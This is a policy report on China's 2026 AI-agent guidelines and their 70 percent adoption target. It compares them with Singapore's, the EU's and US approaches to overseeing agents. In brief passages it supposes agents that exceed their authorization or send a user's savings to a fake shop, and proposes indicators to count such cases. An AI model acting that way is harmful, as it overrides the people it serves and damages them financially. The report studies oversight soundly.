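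Some local governments have set more ambitious targets than the national one. In December 2025, Chongqing's city government promised more than 70 percent by the end of 2026, a year ahead of the national deadline, and more than 80 percent by 2027. Its five-year plan, 重庆市人民政府's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), repeats the national figure of 90 percent for 2030. Because there is no national method for calculating adoption, the city can choose one that makes the result look like a success.

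Shanghai set targets for numbers of devices instead. 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市智能终端产业高质量发展行动方案（2026—2027年）* (2025) aims for at least 10 million each of AI computers, AI phones and other new AI devices by 2027. These numbers are easier to check than Chongqing's percentages, but they measure the size of an industry rather than adoption, and would presumably include phones that Shanghai companies sold abroad.

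### How far the answers diverge

CNNIC publishes the most regular national data. In December 2025 it counted 1.125 billion internet users, of whom 602 million had used generative AI in the previous six months. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) reports that the number of generative AI users had passed 700 million, more than half the population, by the end of June 2026. Xinhua's Chinese report describes the 700 million figure as an estimate.

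The table shows adoption calculated in eight ways, using the latest figures for each. No sales figures for phones with agents seem to be public, so the two rows on phones assume, without evidence, that all of the roughly 134 million phones shipped in China in the first half of 2026 had an agent. They also assume that each mobile internet user has one phone.

| What the rate measures | Calculation or source | Rate |
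|---|---|---|
| People who use generative AI, mid-2026 | Over 700 million of about 1.4 billion | Over 50% |
| Internet users who use generative AI, mid-2026 | 700 million of 1.125 billion (December 2025) | About 62% |
| Internet users who use an AI assistant built into a mobile device, December 2025 | 249 million of 1.125 billion | About 22% |
| New phones with an agent, first half of 2026 | 134 million of 134 million (assumed) | 100% |
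| Phones in use with an agent | 134 million of 1.121 billion (assumed) | About 12% |
| Industrial firms that use large models or agents, 2025 | Survey by the research firm IDC | 47.5% |
| Larger manufacturers that use AI, June 2026 | People's Daily | Over 30% |
| Employed internet users whose work involves AI, December 2025 | CNNIC survey | 13.9% |

On the same assumption about phones, China would have met the target among phones sold but barely started among phones in use. Adoption among phones in use lags far behind because people keep their phones for years, so an official who wanted a good result by 2027 would have reason to count sales.

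The figures for companies are harder to reconcile. The rate for large models and agents is higher than the rate for AI of any kind, even though they are only one part of AI and the survey behind their rate is older. IDC must have used a different sample or definition. "Larger" manufacturers are those above an official revenue threshold, which excludes most of China's roughly 6 million small and medium-sized manufacturers. A rate for all manufacturers would probably be well below 30 percent.

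A company can also count as an adopter when only one department uses AI, which helps explain why the rate for workers is much lower. CNNIC reports that AI is used in more than 70 percent of the business scenarios in China's "leading" smart factories. Although that figure resembles the national target, it measures how widely a few advanced plants use AI rather than how many plants use it.

News reports have already used the wrong denominator for adoption rates. TechNode (2025) reported that 36.5 percent of China's internet users were using generative AI by June 2025. CNNIC's figure was 36.5 percent of the whole population, or 515 million people, who made up about 46 percent of internet users.

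### How close China is

If using a chatbot counts as adoption, China could pass 70 percent soon. The number of generative AI users rose by about 100 million in the first half of 2026. At that pace, it would reach around 800 million, or 71 percent of internet users, by the end of 2026, and 70 percent of the population by about the end of 2027.

The 2030 target makes less sense as a share of the population. At the end of 2025, 80.1 percent of people in China were online, up 1.5 points in a year. At that rate, the share would still be below 88 percent at the end of 2030, too low for 90 percent of the population to be using online agents. The target was probably set with another denominator in mind, or with none.

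Generative AI use is a poor measure of agent use. According to CNNIC's survey, 76 percent of users turn to the software to answer questions, which a chatbot can do without acting on their behalf. The survey has no question about whether people have let an agent book a trip or pay a bill.

Company figures don't separate agent users from people who only chat, either. Xinhua reported in October that Doubao had 382 million monthly users, which includes both groups. Many Doubao users also use rival apps, so adding up the companies' figures would count the same people several times.

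The closest thing to a national figure for agent use is for assistants built into mobile devices, which 41.4 percent of generative AI users had used. But in December 2025 people spent an average of only 5.7 minutes a month on phone makers' assistants, compared with 143.2 minutes on AI companies' own apps, according to data from the analytics firm QuestMobile in CNNIC's report. This suggests that most people were not yet giving these assistants complicated tasks, although low usage time isn't always a bad sign, since setting an alarm takes seconds and a good agent should save its user time. The figure predates the first licensed agent phones, which may have changed habits.

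Adoption also varies widely by age, which national averages don't show. About 31 million internet users aged 60 or over, roughly 18 percent of that group, had used AI by December 2025. Older people who struggle with small buttons and long menus might benefit most from an agent they can talk to, but China could reach 70 percent without most of them using one.

### The indicators promised in Part VI

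The closing part of the guidelines promises a better way to measure progress. According to *China to Promote Innovative Development of AI Agents* (Tang, 2026), the authorities will establish a system of indicators for the development of agents, monitor and assess how the policy is working, and adjust it as they go. Item 4 separately proposes indicators for the intelligent internet, and item 12 calls for reports on how mature agents' technology and applications are.

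None of these passages names an indicator or sets a deadline. By early December 2026, the three bodies did not appear to have published any indicators under Part VI. The first assessment of the policy could therefore come after the 2027 target date, or rely on data that ministries and cities already collect.

The choice of indicators will affect what officials try to achieve. CNNIC reports that Shenzhen's "digital employees", AI systems for government offices, cover 240 work scenarios, have cut the time needed to check documents by 90 percent, and sort residents' requests with 95 percent accuracy. The time saved and the accuracy show whether the software is useful, whereas the number of scenarios shows only how widely the city has installed it. An independent check would make the time and accuracy figures more convincing.

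None of the three figures measures harm. To measure it, the indicators would have to include how often agents exceed their authorization, how many payments users dispute, and how often staff reverse an agent's decision. Payment companies and government offices could supply some of these numbers from complaints and corrections they already handle. The numbers could mislead, because a company with a good complaints system may record more problems than one that ignores its customers.

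### What numerical targets do

A common target can help ministries and local governments coordinate. MIIT licenses phones, health authorities oversee hospitals, and cities give subsidies, so no single body can spread agents through the economy. Huo Fupeng, who heads an innovation centre under the NDRC, called the next one to two years a "critical window" and urged all of society to contribute, according to Xinhua's *China aims for AI application breakthroughs in key sectors* (2025). A deadline and a number make that appeal easier to act on. Companies may also invest more readily if they expect others to. A shop, for example, has little reason to make its ordering system work with agents if none of its customers will have one.

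The target also gives officials a reason to keep agents on the agenda. Yicai reported in July that the central government's 2026 work report called for faster promotion of smart terminals and agents.

China has met some earlier technology targets. The five-year plan that ended in 2025 aimed for the core digital industries to produce 10 percent of GDP, and they reached 10.5 percent in 2024, a year early. They might have grown as fast without the target. But the statistics authorities could measure the industries' output in money, and a city can't raise that figure by installing software that nobody uses.

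The drive to connect the countryside had more mixed results. Over ten years, public programmes helped to bring 5G to every township and 95 percent of villages. The share of rural people online rose by 37 points but was still only 69.5 percent in December 2025. In a national CNNIC survey, 47.9 percent of people who didn't use the internet said this was because they didn't know how to use computers or the internet, while 19.5 percent said they lacked a device. Building more masts would not have solved the most common problem, and selling more AI phones may likewise not get their owners to use the agents on them.

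Provinces are now merging or closing many government apps after too many offices built their own. Jiangsu has banned governments below county level from developing apps for public services, and national rules revised in May 2025 tell officials to prevent "vanity projects" in this field. CNNIC doesn't attribute the duplication to numerical targets, so it isn't evidence that targets have already caused harm, but they could encourage the same habit. The eastern province that promoted DeepSeek and then hardly used it seems to have had this habit too.

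Beijing has tried to limit wasteful AI adoption. Zhu reports in *China's Top Planning Agency Issues Roadmap for Rolling Out National AI+ Action* that the NDRC wanted to prevent "disorderly competition" while carrying out the AI Plus Opinions. The CAC's guide for government offices, which CSET translated, also warns against adopting AI models haphazardly. But neither warning includes a numerical target, and a local official can report that adoption has passed 70 percent much more easily than how many useless projects the city avoided.

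Counting products has similar problems. The national plan for AI in manufacturing, also translated by CSET, aims for 1,000 industrial agents by 2027. One Beijing platform already has more than that, so whether China has met the target depends on what counts as an industrial agent.

The 70 percent target has the same weakness on a larger scale. It shows what the government wants, but using it to measure success could reward the wrong things. An agent that buys the right train ticket every week, one that its owner tried once and deleted, and one that sent its owner's savings to a fake shop could each add one user to the total. The State Council could keep the target and fix much of this by publishing separate rates for devices and agents and counting only people who had used an agent to complete a task in the past month. Chongqing would then have to show that its residents use agents before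 announcing that it had reached 70 percent.

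## How other governments treat AI agents

Several other governments also want agents to spread, and others had begun working on policies for them before China issued its guidelines. Singapore published voluntary advice for companies in January 2026. The EU's general AI law covers agents. US federal agencies are working on technical standards and rely on voluntary commitments from large developers. None of these measures sets a target like China's 70 percent.

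The table compares them as they stood in early December 2026.

| Question | China's guidelines | Singapore's framework | EU AI Act | US federal measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it binding? | No | No | Yes, but the main duties start in 2027 and 2028 | No |
| Does it define agents? | Yes, in one sentence | It lists common features | No; the definition of an AI system covers them | Not in law; security guidance has a working definition |
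| Who must oversee agents? | Users have the final say; regulators oversee sensitive sectors | The organization that deploys the agent | For high-risk systems, the maker designs in human oversight and the deployer assigns people to it | Nobody specifically; existing regulators apply existing laws |
| What must happen before launch? | Possibly filing and tests in sensitive sectors; self-assessment elsewhere | Nothing compulsory; risk assessment and tests recommended | For high-risk systems, risk controls, documentation and a conformity assessment | Nothing specific to agents |
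| Does the state promote adoption? | Yes, in 19 fields | Yes, by helping companies to use agents safely | In general terms, without a target | Yes, as a stated aim of the standards work |

The title of Euronews' *Laws, pledges or an iron grip?* (2026) sums up how the EU, the US and China approach AI in general. "Iron grip" describes China's binding rules on data and online content much better than it does the guidelines.

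### Singapore: advice for the companies that use agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote its framework for organizations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

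The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), came out on 20 May after feedback from more than 60 companies. It advises organizations to limit an agent's powers before using it, make particular people responsible for it, test and monitor it, and train its users.

IMDA recommends requiring a person's approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions such as payments and permanent deletions, and unusual behaviour. Users may add their own limits, such as a maximum price. Item 6 of China's guidelines does not specify which decisions need a person's approval.

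In one of the framework's case studies, the software company Dayos applied similar criteria to IT support requests. It scored each type of request by how much harm a mistake could do, whether staff could undo the mistake, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets | Resolve the request with the user; a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks |
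| 30% | Failed connections between programs | Find the cause and propose a repair, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes | Nothing |

These groups resemble the three decision categories in item 6, but Dayos also had a method for sorting requests into them. A Chinese developer could use the same method without waiting for regulators to issue one.

IMDA also addresses reviewers who approve everything without reading it. It suggests measuring how often reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond, since few refusals and very fast responses may mean they have stopped checking. A reliable agent would also get few refusals, so an organization could distinguish the two cases by occasionally inserting a deliberate mistake and seeing whether reviewers notice.

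Tencent contributed a case study on its coding agent, CodeBuddy. By default, the agent may read files without asking but needs approval to change them, and that approval expires at the end of the session. These rules are more specific than anything about permissions in the Chinese guidelines.

The University of Hong Kong contrasts China's "top-down" approach with Singapore's "bottom-up" one. The contrast is fair, because China's guidelines start from national priorities, while Singapore's IMDA starts from the problems of a company about to deploy an agent.

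### The EU: a general law with postponed duties

The EU AI Act does not mention agents as a separate category. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are broad enough to cover them. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in April that the Act treats agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*).

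A broad definition prevents a developer from escaping the law by calling its product something new. The drawback is that the Act has no rules written for problems typical of agents, such as how long a permission to spend money should last. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

The Act's strictest duties are for "high-risk" systems. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. One reason for the delay, according to Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes* (2026), was that some of the standards and guidance companies need were unfinished.

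| Date | What applies to agents |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Makers must ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious |
| 2 December 2026 | Older systems that generate content must meet the marking rules; new prohibitions take effect |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, postponed from August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices, postponed from August 2027 |

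The December 2026 dates come from *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. On 2 August, authorities began enforcing the rules that had already taken effect, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The Act also bases some duties on what a model can do, which the Chinese guidelines do not. The Commission can consider a model's autonomy and ability to use tools when deciding whether to classify it as posing "systemic risk". If it does, the model's developer must assess and manage severe risks, including those from the model's use in agents. The developer of a very capable model would therefore have many duties in the EU, even though an office assistant built on that model might be subject to few requirements.

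### The United States: standards and pledges

The United States has no national AI law. *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (Chee, 2026) reports that the White House wants light national standards, and that Colorado passed its own AI rules and then limited them.

The main US federal project on agents is the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched on 17 February 2026. NIST supports industry-developed standards, open-source protocols, and research into agents' security and identity. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes its planned guidelines as voluntary.

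Pillsbury's *NIST AI Agent Standards* describes a related NIST project on how an agent proves who it is and what it may do. China's identity codes address the same problem and are already in use, whereas NIST was still collecting comments in the spring.

NIST promotes agents as openly as the Chinese authorities do. Its *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* names wide adoption as an aim, along with "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". China's guidelines differ in that they go through the economy field by field and include courts and the guidance of public opinion.

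US security agencies and foreign partners have also published advice for organizations that adopt agents. Its working definition, quoted by the legal blog Global Policy Watch, covers systems of one or more agents that rely on an AI model to interpret and reason. However, Nair cites the Congressional Research Service as saying on 6 July that it knew of no US government guidance specifically on agentic AI. The service may have missed the security advice or not counted it.

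Large developers have made broader promises in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Small companies that build agents on these developers' models have not made the same promises.

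### An agent that screens job applicants

Suppose a small company sells employers an agent that reads applications, interviews people by chat, ranks them and rejects those at the bottom.

China's guidelines don't settle whether the company must file its product or may do its own assessment. Item 27, on employment, doesn't mention hiring.

China's Personal Information Protection Law is clearer, requiring an impact assessment before anyone uses personal data for automated decisions. Job applicants can ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them, and can refuse one made by software alone. These duties fall mainly on the employer, so the maker would need to build a product that lets the employer explain the rankings and pass cases to a person.

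Singapore's framework would not require anything of a company that makes a recruitment agent, but it includes a similar case as an example. X0PA, which sells recruitment agents, requires a human to approve the shortlist and the final selection. It shows recruiters the reasons for each score, lets them overrule the agent, and trains them to recognize likely errors, such as misjudging someone with an unusual career. This is sensible, but a recruiter who reviews only the shortlist would never see a good applicant whom the agent had ranked too low.

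The EU will eventually demand the most. Hiring tools are among the high-risk systems listed in Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus*, so from 2 December 2027 the maker will have to:

1. identify risks, including discrimination, and reduce them;
2. check that its data are suitable and examine them for bias;
3. document how the agent works and make it keep logs;
4. design it so that a person can understand, overrule and stop it;
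5. assess whether it meets the Act's requirements and register it in an EU database.

The agent must already tell applicants that they are chatting with AI. With limited exceptions, it also may not try to read people's emotions at work, as AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* explains. EU data protection law also restricts decisions made entirely by software.

The delay could also let a company that starts selling its agent in 2026 avoid the high-risk duties for some time. Under Article 111 of the Act, those duties generally apply to a system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. An agent whose maker keeps adding abilities would probably lose that exemption.

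In the United States, no federal rule requires the maker of an AI agent to register it or have it tested. Forkast's *What Is Agent Compliance?* notes that existing duties, including those on employment discrimination, still apply when an agent does the work. The maker may be liable as well as the employer. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California ruled in 2024 that a rejected applicant could pursue a discrimination claim against a maker of screening software. But applicants can bring such a case only after they have been harmed and suspect that software treated them unfairly.

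In December 2026, older laws on data and discrimination would therefore help a rejected applicant in any of these places more than measures aimed at agents would. Only the EU has set a date from which makers must check a product for unfair rejections before selling it.

### Whether China was first

Nair called the guidelines the world's first national governance framework for agents. Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, had announced IMDA's framework in Davos on 22 January 2026, about three and a half months before the guidelines came out. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a press release from her ministry, MDDI, calls IMDA's framework the world's first comprehensive guide to deploying agents responsibly.

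Singapore had a dedicated government framework for agents before China did, though it could be seen as advice to companies rather than national policy. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that China's guidelines may be the first national plan to combine oversight of agents with their promotion across the whole economy. MLex's description of them as China's own first national framework for agents is the easiest to defend.

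The guidelines are not law, so claims that they are the first law on AI agents are wrong. The Wire's *China's Landmark Framework for Agentic AI and Why It Matters*, an Indian commentary, calls them the first comprehensive "statutory" framework. In April 2026, before the guidelines existed, Cullen International's *The rise of AI agents in China* called China the first country to regulate agents specifically, so that claim must refer to earlier measures.

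Singapore, China and the US security agencies had all issued guidance specifically on autonomous agents by mid-2026. Forkast, the website that published Nair's article, has also published the opposite claim, in a guide to agent compliance, that no major jurisdiction had done so.

### Foreign reactions and influence

No foreign government appears to have responded formally to the guidelines, and the large foreign AI developers have said little about them publicly. Most of the business reaction has come from law firms, consultants and companies that sell compliance software. Their wording can make the guidelines seem stricter than they are. For example, Hogan Lovells' digest calls the Chinese document "rules" and a Singaporean one a "playbook", although neither is binding.

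In a commentary in The Wire, Pravin Kaushal warns that democracies cannot copy the Chinese approach uncritically, because the same systems that make public services efficient also allow surveillance and control of information. But Kaushal thinks China has shown that governments can answer hard questions about agents' authority and identity, and asks when India will start. The warning is well founded, but the praise is premature because the guidelines mostly list these questions and leave the answers to later rules.

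The most detailed academic response is a working paper by Larry Catá Backer, a law professor at Penn State. It compares the guidelines with measures from the EU, Singapore, the United States and others, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Backer on China's Regulation of Agentic AI in Comparative Perspective* (2026). Backer finds that governments use the same words, such as "oversight" and "accountability", for different purposes. The EU mainly aims to protect fundamental rights and Singapore mainly aims to protect market integrity, while China pursues "socialist modernization" under the party-state. But he suggests that the texts may differ less than the rhetoric around them.

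Backer also argues that none of these measures adequately addresses what happens when agents do the work of government. This criticism applies strongly to China, because its guidelines promote agents for government approvals and court work. In those settings, item 6 protects the official or judge who uses the agent but not the person whose licence or liberty is at stake.

There is no clear sign that another jurisdiction has drawn on the guidelines. Singapore updated its framework 12 days after China published its guidelines, but IMDA attributes the changes to feedback from companies and doesn't mention China in its list of revisions. Both documents include human checkpoints and limits on agents' powers, but these were already in Singapore's January version, so the similarities are not evidence of Chinese influence.

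On 17 July 2026, China released a Global Cooperation Initiative on Agent Mutual Trust, Interconnection, and Interoperability, which Forkast interprets as an attempt to shape how agents communicate across borders. Other countries may find the initiative easier to accept than its May guidelines, because a government can adopt a standard for connecting agents without adopting China's policies on courts or public opinion.
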